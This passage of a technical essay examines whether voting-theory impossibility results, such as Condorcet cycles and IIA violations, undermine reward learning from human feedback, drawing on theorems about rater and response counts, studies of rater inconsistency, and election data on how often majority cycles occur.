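A lower bound on the probability of a loop under impartial culture carries over to smoothed analysis. If the starting profile is uniformly random, it remains so after adding the noise in Flanigan and colleagues' model. The probability of a loop under impartial culture is therefore the average, over all starting profiles, of the probability after noise is added, and some starting profile must give a probability at least as high as this average. So if a rule satisfies IIA and is not close to a degenerate rule under impartial culture, the adversary can choose a starting profile that keeps the probability of a loop at or above Keller's bound at every noise level.

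The same theorems nearly answer Flanigan and colleagues' open question for rules that return a full ranking, which is the version that matters for rewards. To pass their test, a rule must violate IIA with vanishing probability at all noise levels, including the highest, where every ranking is equally likely. Any ranking rule that meets this condition can be turned into one that satisfies IIA exactly. For each pair of responses and each way the raters can divide over them, the new rule always returns the result that the original returns most often. The two rules differ only on profiles where IIA failed, so the new rule's outcome is still almost always a ranking. Mossel's theorem then implies that the new rule is close to a degenerate rule, and so is the original.

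*Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) reports a result of this kind, in which rules that always return a ranking and respect IIA on most profiles must be close to dictatorships. Local non-dictatorship excludes rules that nearly always copy one rater. With three responses, the remaining rules nearly always reverse one rater's ranking or nearly always put the same response first or last, and under impartial culture no developer would want either kind.

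A rule that almost never produces a loop under impartial culture can still produce one almost every time from another starting profile, even with noise. Suppose a rule follows the majority on a pair when more than 51 per cent of raters agree, and otherwise follows rater 1. It satisfies IIA because it decides each pair separately. With 100,000 uniformly random rankings, the split on each pair almost always lies between 49 and 51 per cent, so the rule almost always copies rater 1, and it produces a loop in fewer than one in a billion profiles. If the same number of raters instead start in the three equal camps of the earlier example, with Mallows noise at φ = 0.5, average support for each step of the cycle is 52.4 per cent. This is above the threshold, so the rule almost always follows the majority on all three pairs and produces a loop.

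## Few raters, many responses: whether the theorems reach feedback data

The last example involved 100,000 raters and three responses. In practice, a developer usually gets judgments from only one or a few people on each prompt, while a language model could give a practically unlimited number of responses. Premise 3 assumes that theorems about many voters and few alternatives still apply to such data.

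Xia's 2020 theorems fix m and let n grow. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Xia co-wrote, instead fixes n and lets m grow, to cover applications in which n is relatively small and m much larger. It lists RLHF as one of them.

### More responses, more cycles

Under impartial culture, three raters who rank three responses produce a Condorcet cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6 per cent. The figure is 6.9 per cent with five raters and 7.5 per cent with seven, and it levels off at about 8.8 per cent with very many. The number of responses matters much more than the number of raters. Adding a fourth response raises the three-rater figure to 17 per cent.

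A short argument gives the trend for larger m. Under impartial culture, the way a rater orders the first three responses carries no information about how the same rater orders the next three. We can therefore split the m responses into separate sets of three, each with its own independent 1/18 chance of a cycle. For three raters this gives

$$\Pr(\text{no cycle}) \le \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor m/3 \rfloor}$$

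where ⌊m/3⌋ is the number of complete sets. With 100 responses, the chance of a cycle is at least 84 per cent, and with 1,000 a cycle is all but certain. The true figures are higher, because the argument ignores cycles that mix responses from different sets.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves the general result. For any number of raters from three up,

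$$\Pr(\text{Condorcet cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 m}$$

with positive constants c₁ and c₂. Under impartial culture the same constants work for every n. The paper also proves the bound for the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on down to the last. Equal weights give impartial culture.

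Unequal weights make cycles rarer. If three responses have weights x, y and z, the chance that three raters produce a cycle is

$$\frac{12\,(xyz)^2}{(x+y+z)^3 (x+y)(y+z)(z+x)}$$

which is 1/18 when the weights are equal and 2.5 per cent when they are 4, 2 and 1. Separate sets of three are still independent under the Luce model, so the earlier argument carries over. If no response has more than four times the weight of another, every set of three has at least a 1.8 per cent chance of a cycle, and 300 responses contain a cycle at least 83 per cent of the time.

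The paper uses n for responses and m for raters, the reverse of the usual notation in voting theory. This may be why Dong and colleagues, when summarising the paper, attribute the rising probability of a cycle to a growing number of raters. Adding raters often makes cycles less likely. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, going from three raters to 101 cuts the chance of a cycle from 2.5 per cent to less than one in a thousand.

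### What the Luce model assumes

More raters help because the Luce model contains no lasting disagreement. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \lambda_b}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights. All the raters share one set of rewards and differ only in their random draws. A single reward therefore describes the population perfectly, and the cycles appear because a small panel is an unreliable sample of it.

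So the theorem is a serious obstacle to finding a reward that agrees with every majority of a three-person panel, but a much weaker obstacle to finding one that suits the population the panel came from. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* draws the stronger conclusion that models trained by RLHF will "fail to effectively represent human preferences". However, in the Luce model, a Bradley-Terry fit with enough comparisons would recover the right rewards.

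The theorem also requires all the weights to stay between two fixed positive numbers, A and B, however many responses there are. If B is four times A, a rater prefers the best response to the worst only 80 per cent of the time. A ratio of 999 would allow responses that lose 99.9 per cent of their comparisons with the best. The theorem holds for any fixed ratio, but a larger ratio makes the constant c₂ smaller, so cycles may not become likely until there are many more responses.

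A fixed range also means that if a thousand responses fall between A and B, many of them must be almost equally good. That is plausible for a chatbot's paraphrases of one decent answer, but less so for all possible text, most of which is far worse than anything a developer would show a rater.

### Whether the best response escapes the cycles

A cycle among mediocre responses might not matter to a developer who mainly wants the model to find the best response. In an example from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility*, three responses beat one another in a loop, with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 per cent, but a fourth beats all three, with majorities of 53, 52 and 51 per cent. No reward can match every majority, but a reward that ranks the fourth response first still identifies the winner.

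Under impartial culture, such cases are common when m is small. With three raters and four responses, some response still beats all the others in about a third of the profiles that contain a cycle. But the chance that any response beats all the others falls as m grows:

| Responses, m | Cycle somewhere, 3 raters | One response beats all others, 3 raters | One response beats all others, very many raters |
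|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 94% | 91% |
| 4 | 17% | 89% | 82% |
| 9 | at least 30% | 70% | 55% |
| 100 | at least 84% | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | almost certain | 9% | 1% |

For the Luce model with weights in a fixed range, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* proves that the chance of such a winner shrinks in proportion to

$$m^{\,1 - n/\lceil n/2 \rceil}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half the number of raters, rounded up. With three raters the rate is one over the square root of m, and with any even number it is 1/m. Lisa Sauermann had already proved this rate for impartial culture with an odd number of raters. The paper adds that the chance still tends to zero if a minority of the raters hold arbitrary, even coordinated, preferences, as long as more than half of the panel follows the Luce model.

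The rate is asymptotic, and the proof's explicit upper bound is far too loose for practical values of m. With three raters and equal weights, the bound falls below one only when m exceeds about 10³⁰. The paper's simulations follow the predicted rate at much smaller values of m, so the looseness comes from the method of proof.

The result holds even when there is a clear favourite. Suppose one response has 99 times the weight of every other, so that each rater prefers it to any given rival 99 per cent of the time. With three raters, it beats every rival 97 per cent of the time when there are 100 responses, 78 per cent of the time when there are 1,000, and 28 per cent of the time when there are 10,000. With a million responses, the figure is below 1 per cent. The favourite loses to a rival when at least two of the three raters prefer that rival. With 10,000 responses, each rater places about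 100 rivals above the favourite by chance, and two raters will often place the same rival above it.

Yet the favourite still wins 99 per cent of its comparisons on average, far more than any rival, so a Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled comparisons would rank it first by a wide margin. The reward is therefore right in this case, even though the panel's majority is wrong.

In *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set under Impartial Culture*, Berchenko and Liu (2026) study how large the Smith set is when no single response wins. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If it had only a few members, a developer could ignore cycles among lower-ranked responses. Berchenko and Liu prove that, for a fixed odd number of raters under impartial culture, the probability that the set contains every response tends to one as the number of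 responses, m, grows. With three raters and 1,000 responses, the set contains every response about five times in six, and a single majority cycle then runs through all 1,000.

Lin and colleagues find that the defeats can also be lopsided. Under impartial culture with enough responses, in almost every profile, each response has a rival that every rater, with at most one exception, prefers to it. But they also prove that for a large enough fixed number of raters n, as the number of responses m grows, there is almost always a group of k responses such that, for every rival, nearly a 1 − 1/k share of the raters prefer some member of the group. With three responses, that is nearly two thirds of the raters. A chatbot that offered three different answers could therefore satisfy many raters whom no single answer would.

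Neither result fully answers the objection, because under impartial culture all the responses are equally good, so even a loop through all of them is a loop among near-equals. Testing the objection requires responses that differ in quality by more than a fixed range of weights allows.

Mallows noise around a shared ranking is such a case. Suppose three raters all start from the same ranking of m responses, with φ at 0.5. If that ranking is split into consecutive groups of three, each group has a 3.1 per cent chance of a cycle, independently of the others. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 64 per cent with 100 responses and at least 95 per cent with 300. By Xia's theorem, cycles vanish in this setting as raters are added, but with only three raters a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

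But here the best response usually still wins. Each rater puts it first at least half the time, however many responses there are, because noise rarely moves much worse responses above it. So with probability at least one half, two or more of the three raters put it first, and it then beats every rival. The objection holds if quality keeps falling down the list, but fails if many responses are nearly as good as the best.

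In the shared-ranking case, with m fixed and Mallows noise, the probability that the favoured option beats all the others tends to one as the number of raters n grows. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) call this limit trivial in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* and study how fast the probability approaches it.

### Which responses count towards m

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* acknowledges that labelers typically rank only a few responses. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine at a time, which looks far from the limit of infinitely many responses.

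The larger count matters because a reward model also scores responses that no rater has seen. Training then searches for responses with high scores, and it may settle on one that was never in the data. There is a fact about whether most raters would prefer that response to its rivals, but the labels don't record it. The theorems about large m describe these unrecorded majority preferences.

The reward model's features also affect the number of responses, m, because the model treats responses it cannot distinguish as one. A developer could reduce m by using a coarser reward model, but that model would mispredict how raters divide over the merged responses. Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off on synthetic data and on three real datasets of preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The loss was often lowest when the features had an intermediate number of dimensions.

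### How many raters the guarantees need

Even with m fixed at a modest number, a theorem about the limit of many raters may require more raters than any developer could hire. The general bounds for ties and for small groups of strategic raters depend on p, the smallest probability that the noise gives to any ranking. According to Flanigan and colleagues, the existing bounds on the chance of a violation grow in proportion to

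$$\frac{1}{p^{3/2}}$$

so they become uninformative when some rankings are extremely unlikely.

Under Mallows noise, the least likely ranking is a complete reversal, with probability p. An illustrative bound of exactly 1/(p^(3/2)√n), which uses the rate in n for ties and sets every other constant to one, drops below one only when n exceeds 1/p³. At φ = 0.5, that requires about 9,000 raters for three responses, 31 million for four and almost a trillion for five. For the nine responses that an InstructGPT contractor might rank, it requires about 10³⁹.

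These are limits on what the general proof can guarantee, and the violations may vanish much sooner. Flanigan and colleagues therefore analysed Mallows noise directly, without p. They found that the number of raters needed to make ties and small-group manipulation rare grows only polynomially with m under plurality and the Borda count, but can grow exponentially under veto and minimax.

An example with veto, which counts only last places, shows why. Suppose that before noise is added, half of the raters rank a first and b second, the other half rank b first and a second, and everyone ranks 18 other responses below them in the same order. Neither a nor b has any last places, so they tie. The tie breaks only if noise moves a or b to last place in at least one ranking. At φ = 0.5, the probability that a given rater puts a or b last is about three in a million, so with 10,000 raters, a and b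 still tie 97 per cent of the time.

Under the Borda count, swapping a and b in a single ranking changes the difference between their scores. With 10,000 raters, noise makes thousands of such swaps, and an exact tie remains less than 1 per cent of the time. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that Mallows noise generally helps most with rules that respond to small changes throughout a ranking. Most such changes don't affect minimax, which scores each response only by its worst defeat.

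This is encouraging for Bradley-Terry rewards because they are linked to the Borda count, but it applies only to ties and small groups. For cycles, the number of raters needed depends on how the responses differ in quality.

If all raters share a true ranking and have Mallows noise with φ at 0.5, each rater orders any given pair correctly with probability at least 2/3. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits the chance that the majority gets a given pair wrong to e^(−n/18). Adding this up over all pairs gives

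$$\Pr(\text{any majority is wrong}) \le \frac{m(m-1)}{2}\, e^{-n/18}$$

Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent takes about 150 raters for nine responses, 320 for a thousand and 570 for a million. The required number of raters grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses, so a huge number of responses would not rule out the smoothed guarantee if a few hundred people ranked them all. In the shared-ranking case, premise 3 fails mainly because there are so few raters.

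Many more raters are needed when the responses have similar Luce weights. Suppose the logarithms of the weights of m responses are evenly spaced across a fixed range. The true margin between neighbouring responses is then proportional to 1/m, while with n raters the chance variation in the observed split is proportional to 1/√n. Majorities can follow the true order only when n is at least of the order of m². A thousand responses would therefore require roughly a million raters, each ranking all thousand.

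### When one person is the majority

Another defence of reward learning uses the scarcity of labels as an advantage. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice although the Borda count violates majority conditions. They answer that real datasets have a special structure. Their assumption has three parts:

- Exactly one rater compares each pair of responses.
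- Different raters may label different pairs.
- The labels may form cycles, even when they all come from one rater.

Under this assumption, Xiao and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit satisfies the Condorcet criterion and pairwise majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted order to match the majority relation whenever that relation has no cycle.

With one label per pair, each comparison is a complete win or a complete loss, so a response's Borda count equals the number of rivals it beats. If there is no cycle, the first response beats all m − 1 others, the second beats m − 2, and so on down to zero, so the Borda order is the majority order. The fit agrees with the Copeland rule for the same reason.

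The assumption requires a label for every pair of responses, which means 36 labels for nine responses and 499,500 for a thousand. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier counterexample in which a fitted model violates pairwise majority consistency because some pairs were compared more often than others. Many public datasets compare only two responses per prompt, so a cycle on any one prompt is impossible and the guarantee is trivial.

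Whenever the theorem constrains the ranking, some response wins all its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are finite only if developers penalize large rewards.

Xiao and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, the fit still violates the Pareto condition, which they define in terms of the recorded comparisons. If one rater prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, all three responses get equal rewards, even though the only label on a and b favours a. They attribute this to allowing individual raters to be inconsistent.

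The more serious problem is that a "majority" may be one person. In InstructGPT's procedure, a contractor who saw a prompt ranked all the responses to it. If nobody else ranked them, the majority relation on that prompt is that contractor's ranking. The ranking contains no cycle, and the fitted reward reproduces it exactly, even though a different contractor could have produced the opposite order.

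Dividing the pairs among several raters brings in more people but can create cycles that appear in no individual's ranking. Under impartial culture, one rater who ranks three responses never produces a cycle, and three raters who each rank all three produce a majority cycle 5.6 per cent of the time. If a different rater labels each of the three pairs, a cycle occurs 25 per cent of the time. Even when all raters share a true ranking, with Mallows noise at φ = 0.5, splitting the pairs produces a cycle 19 per cent of the time, against 3.1 per cent for three complete rankings.

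The earlier colour example, in which 60 per cent rank blue, red, green and 40 per cent rank red, green, blue, provides a test of how well one label represents a population. Suppose a developer draws a new rater at random for each pair. Every rater prefers red to green, and the other two labels can come out in four ways:

| Winner, blue against red | Winner, blue against green | Fitted order | Probability |
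|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | blue, red, green | 36% |
| Blue | Green | all equal (cycle) | 24% |
| Red | Blue | red, blue, green | 24% |
| Red | Green | red, green, blue | 16% |

The fit satisfies both of Xiao and colleagues' conditions in all four cases, but it recovers the population's majority order in only one, which occurs 36 per cent of the time. It puts red first 40 per cent of the time.

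More labels per pair make the majority more reliable, but slowly. If the population splits 60–40 on a pair, a single rater agrees with the population's majority 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three raters does so 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of five does so 68 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 65 raters for that pair.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on sparse labels, calling the consistency "largely incidental", a result of the cost of collecting more than one label per comparison. For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend training on the majority's choice for each pair, though they note that this would require many more labelers and much more data.

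Even with one label per pair, the guarantee holds only if the reward model fits each prompt separately, but reward models are useful because they generalise across prompts. Suppose a developer collects labels on thousands of similar prompts, each with the same three styles of answer, and raters divide over the styles as they do over the colours. A model that learns one reward for each style combines the single labels from all these prompts. The combined labels have the population's splits of 60–40, 60–40 and 100–0, so the best fit again puts red's counterpart 0.31 above blue's, against the majority's preference.

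## Whether real rater disagreement behaves like independent noise, and how often it is cyclic

Combining labels from thousands of prompts averages out individual mistakes, but not lasting disagreements between people. Xia's theorems require noise that is independent from one rater to the next. Premise 4 is that real disagreement behaves like this noise, and whether it does depends on why raters disagree.

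### Slips, stable differences and multiple good answers

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. That rate would arise if everyone had the same view of which response is better but each label had a 16 per cent chance of being a mistake. It would also arise if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 84 per cent of people firmly preferred one response and 16 per cent the other.

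Asking the same people again would tell these populations apart. In the first, raters match their own earlier label only 72.6 per cent of the time, no more often than they match a stranger's. In the second they always match it. More generally, suppose rater i picks a over b with probability pᵢ each time and does not remember the earlier answer. Then

$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

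where the variance is taken across raters. If the gap is zero, all the disagreement comes from wavering, and a large gap means that people differ in lasting ways.

Raters may also disagree because several responses are good. Someone who finds two responses equally acceptable may pick one now and the other next time. This looks like carelessness, but a more careful rater would be no more consistent. Developers can detect this only if they let raters mark both responses as acceptable.

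| Source of disagreement | Same rater, asked again | Place in Xia's model |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Often changes the answer | Noise |
| Stable differences | Repeats the answer | Starting profile |
| Several acceptable answers | Changes a forced choice, but accepts both if allowed | Noise, if the choice is arbitrary |

Xia's theorems permit stable differences, but if most disagreement is of this kind, whether a cycle exists depends mainly on where the raters start.

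### Asking the same person twice

Few feedback datasets allow this test, because developers seldom have one person rate the same output twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated ratings in two that do. In PRISM, about 1,500 people in 75 countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

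PRISM contains 683 cases in which one person scored two nearly identical items. The scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of these, or 20 per cent. The median rater, however, was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their pairs. Both figures can be right only if the raters with the most pairs were inconsistent much less often than the others.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt and response were identical each time, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no real opinion, and another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then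 evasive. The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases show how much a rating can change, but not how often an identical item gets the same score.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared prompts with similar wording. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of 281 comparisons, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12 per cent. One rater scored two requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. When one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other, raters reversed the order by more than 15 points in 8 per cent of 392 comparisons. This last figure is more relevant to voting theorems, because a profile records only the order of the options, and a score can change a lot without changing that order.

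Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the errors lean in one direction, so inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common mean. Raters who contradicted themselves less than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and across raters the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

Carelessness could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose a rater would score a set of dangerous prompts at 95 but enters a random number three times in ten. The rater's average falls to 81.5, even though the random scores favour neither end of the scale. For rankings, this is the random replacement that Flanigan and colleagues' model allows. The causation could also run the other way, since a rater who gives nearly everything 100 can hardly be inconsistent.

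Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing raters at random would also have changed some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes. The result still shows how much a small panel's majority can depend on who is on it.

Some of the evidence supports premise 4. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so inconsistency does not seem to be concentrated in one kind of person. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect raters to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with judgments about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or appropriate.

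### Consistent raters who still disagree

Raters can each be consistent and still disagree because they interpret the question differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Asking each rater the same question twice would not reveal this difference. Their disagreement belongs in the starting profile, although clearer instructions might remove it.

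Other differences would remain whatever instructions raters were given. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep special privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups. Overall, 49 per cent wanted to keep them and 48 per cent preferred equal treatment. But 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. A small random error could change which side leads nationally without changing these ethnic and regional divisions.

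Chua and colleagues focus mainly on prompts with several good answers. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a model could reasonably say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They recruited 20 Malaysians and had three of them judge each prompt, accepting or rejecting each of three responses separately. After filtering, they had 963 judgments on 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two raters. On 21 prompts only one response was, and on the remaining prompt none was.

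Chance would produce almost the same result. Raters accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If each judgment had been independent and random, with a 65 per cent chance of acceptance, about 86 prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses, 18 would have had one, and two or three would have had none. So the count cannot show whether the prompts had several good answers or the raters accepted responses indiscriminately. The raters' written reasons are better evidence of multiple valid answers, since Chua and colleagues found coherent local, practical or cultural grounds for responses that a single-winner rule would discard. They built the prompts around value-laden topics from Malaysian online discussions, so 79 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary requests.

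Accept-or-reject judgments can never produce a Condorcet cycle. A majority prefers a to b when more raters accept only a than accept only b. Adding the raters who accept both to each side does not change which side is larger, so a beats b exactly when a has more acceptances in total. Majority preference therefore follows the order of the acceptance totals, which cannot contain a cycle.

Forcing raters to choose can create conflict where there was little. If 70 per cent of raters accept a, 60 per cent accept b, and raters toss a coin whenever they accept both or neither, the expected split is only 55 to 45. If everyone accepts all three responses and ranks them at random, the result is exactly impartial culture, and cycles are as common as they are under that model. These cycles do little harm, because everyone accepts every response in them.

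### Errors that raters share

Raters often share instructions, interfaces and habits, and these influences can affect the theorems in two different ways.

A constant bias, such as a tendency to favour longer responses, need not violate independence, because Xia's model can include it in each rater's distribution. The theorems then apply but guarantee only that the majorities are consistent. As more raters join, the majority becomes more likely to prefer the longer response, whether or not it is better.

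Independence fails when something unpredictable affects many raters at once. An ambiguous instruction might mislead everyone on one prompt and nobody on the next. If any two raters' labels on a pair have correlation ρ, and each rater picks a with probability p, the variance of the share who pick a is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

If raters are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is only 0.01, 10,000 raters are no more reliable than 99 independent ones. The share then typically varies by about 5 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 independent raters, and hiring more raters barely helps.

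This weakens the pessimistic results as well as the optimistic ones. In the earlier example of three equal camps with Mallows noise at φ = 0.5, average support for each step of the cycle was 52.4 per cent. Independent noise almost never overturns that margin in a group of several thousand, but shared errors that move the vote by 5 points could often do so.

AI-assisted labelling can lead raters to make the same errors. Suppose the true order of three responses is abc, and raters label each pair separately. For each pair, a rater has a 30 per cent chance of copying an AI system's suggestion, which is the same for everyone. Otherwise the rater judges alone and is right two times in three. When the suggestion is wrong, only about 47 per cent of raters choose the better response, so the majority of a large panel almost certainly gets the pair wrong.

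If the suggestions are wrong on one pair in ten, independently for each pair, the majorities form a cycle 9 per cent of the time. Usually this happens because only the suggestion on a against c is wrong, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If raters made errors independently of one another, the chance of a cycle would fall exponentially as raters were added, but with shared suggestions it stays near 9 per cent. If the suggestions came from a single score for each response, they would always be consistent, so copying them could spread a wrong order but not create a cycle.

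Noise that affects every rater identically can leave an impossibility in place. If an interface fault swaps the labels of a and b for every rater, an even split between a and b stays even, and a cycle through a, b and c only reverses direction. Correlation can also help, as in Koehler and Mossel's model, where cycles disappear when agreement across the whole group is strong enough.

No one has yet estimated ρ for raters' errors from PRISM or PluriHarms. PluriHarms could provide some evidence, because nearly all of its 100 raters scored the same seven pairs of similar prompts. If a change of wording moved most raters' scores in the same direction, that would be a shared effect, while movement in both directions would look more like independent errors. But for prompts with the same meaning, Ghafouri and colleagues report only the size of the changes, not their direction. The independence that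 premise 4 needs is therefore still an assumption, and the many influences that raters share are a reason to doubt it.

### The missing count of cycles among raters

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often human raters' majority preferences over AI responses form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* cites an election study as its real-world example of cycles. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) lists work by that study's author among studies of Danish elections.

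Counting cycles directly requires several people to rank the same three or more responses, and most feedback data lack this. PrefLib hosts one public dataset that has it, from Google DeepMind's experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements meant to express a group's common ground. In each of 2,710 groups, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written based on their opinions. The experiments then used Schulze's method, a voting rule that can pick a winner even when there is a cycle, to choose one statement.

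Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used these rankings to test ways of fitting rewards. Before fitting, their method discards enough majority preferences to break any cycles, but they do not report how many groups had cycles.

Their results allow a rough estimate of how much the groups agreed. A standard linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous preferences, 22.7 per cent of other majority preferences and 17.5 per cent overall. For the overall rate to be 17.5 per cent, about a quarter of the preferences must have been unanimous. Five people ranking at random would all agree on a given pair 6 per cent of the time, so these groups agreed far more than chance would predict.

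That level of agreement is compatible with very different numbers of cycles. If each group shared a true ranking with Mallows noise at φ of about 0.47, a quarter of pairs would be unanimous and 3 to 7 per cent of groups would have a cycle. If instead a fifth of the groups agreed completely and the rest ranked at random, about the same share of pairs would be unanimous, but roughly one group in six would have a cycle. Both populations are hypothetical, and counting the cycles directly would be much better than relying on either. With 2,710 groups, the standard error on a true rate of 5 per cent would be about 0.4 percentage points.

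Even that count would need careful interpretation. According to the GreaterWrong post *habermas machine*, the system generates 16 candidate statements from five people's opinions, predicts how each person would rank them, and picks a winner in a simulated election. Because the system tailors the statements to the group, they may divide it less than ordinary chatbot answers would, or may be so similar that people rank them almost arbitrarily.

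Five people are also a small sample, and a cycle among them need not exist in the wider population. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman treat this as a separate question in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, asking how often a procedure applied to a sample matches the population's majority preferences. For a developer training a model for millions of users, the population's order matters more than the sample's. Repeated rankings by the same people would help separate lasting cycles from those caused by slips. PrefLib has one small dataset of this kind, in which 19 people ranked eight landscape images twice, shown in a different order each time.

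### The record from elections

Elections provide much better evidence, though about voting rather than rating. Adrian van Deemen's *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014) reviewed the literature when opinions on the paradox ranged from "very relevant" to "practically irrelevant". Barbaro and Kurella describe its conclusion as far from settled, largely because reliable data were scarce. Most election ballots record only a first choice, which is not enough to find a cycle.

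Barbaro and Kurella avoided this problem by using post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated options last. Each election had about 1,700 respondents on average.

Cycles prevented a Condorcet winner in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. To measure sampling error, the researchers redrew each survey's respondents at random 10,000 times. About three quarters of the redrawn Peruvian samples had no cycle. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

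Cycles can also occur below the winner, which matters for a reward that has to rank every response. Barbaro and Kurella checked all 8,099 sets of three options and found cycles in five, or 0.06 per cent. Under impartial culture, a large electorate would have produced about 710 cycles.

They also ran what amounts to a smoothed analysis with real starting profiles. They added an independent random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, converted the results into rankings, and repeated this 10,000 times for each election. Cycles appeared in more than 5 per cent of the repetitions in only four elections, including Peru's, where the figure was 10.7 per cent. This is the best support for the claim that noise rarely produces cycles when the starting profiles are real. It does not test whether real errors are independent, because the researchers made the noise independent.

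The treatment of ties can change the results. For Iceland's 2003 election, 11 per cent of the redrawn samples had a cycle, which Barbaro and Kurella attribute to the many respondents who rated parties equally. Adding noise, which breaks such ties, reduced the figure to 2 per cent. Barbaro and Kurella also cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections, most of which had no strict Condorcet winner, although all had at least one weak winner. Counting every election without a strict winner as a paradox would therefore give a very different result from counting only cycles.

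Smaller and less political votes are closer to what raters do. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports figures from Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service. Among the service's non-political polls, 83 per cent of those with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300. The polls without a winner may have had ties rather than cycles, especially the small ones. The higher rate in large polls suggests that many of the failures came from small samples, because deep cycles like the one with three equal camps would have shown up more reliably with more votes. However, large polls may also differ from small ones in their topics and number of options.

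An earlier study, *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*, reconstructed possible voter preferences for seven elections and found a consistent majority order in six. It concluded that such orders may be more common in practice than theory suggests, which agrees with the later evidence.

### Why voters may be more orderly than raters

Voters usually judge a few well-known parties with recognisable political positions. A primer from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government reports that preferences in partisan elections largely line up on a left–right spectrum. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties they placed further from themselves on that spectrum. Voters were less likely to rank centre parties last, which makes their preferences roughly single-peaked.

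The 2017 Dutch election shows how this prevents a cycle even when the majorities are narrow. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, since D66 also beat GroenLinks. But only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, then the VVD, then D66, which is the only ranking that favors both reversals. Random resampling was very unlikely to add enough of these respondents without also adding others whose rankings offset theirs.

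A single political dimension does not fully explain why majority cycles were rare. Two dimensions were enough to describe people's ratings in 34 per cent of the elections, and three were enough in another 49 per cent. In theory, cycles are easy to construct in two or more dimensions, so their rarity suggests that moderately similar preferences are enough to prevent them, even when those preferences are not perfectly single-peaked. This is encouraging for feedback too, because raters presumably share some strong standards, such as preferring a correct answer to a false one.

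Open-ended text lacks some of this structure. Raters often see responses for the first time and judge them by several standards at once. Halpern and colleagues also point out that a language model tends to produce many versions of a few basic answers. Raters may have only slight, idiosyncratic preferences among these versions, which would make their rankings closer to impartial culture than voters' rankings of well-known parties are.

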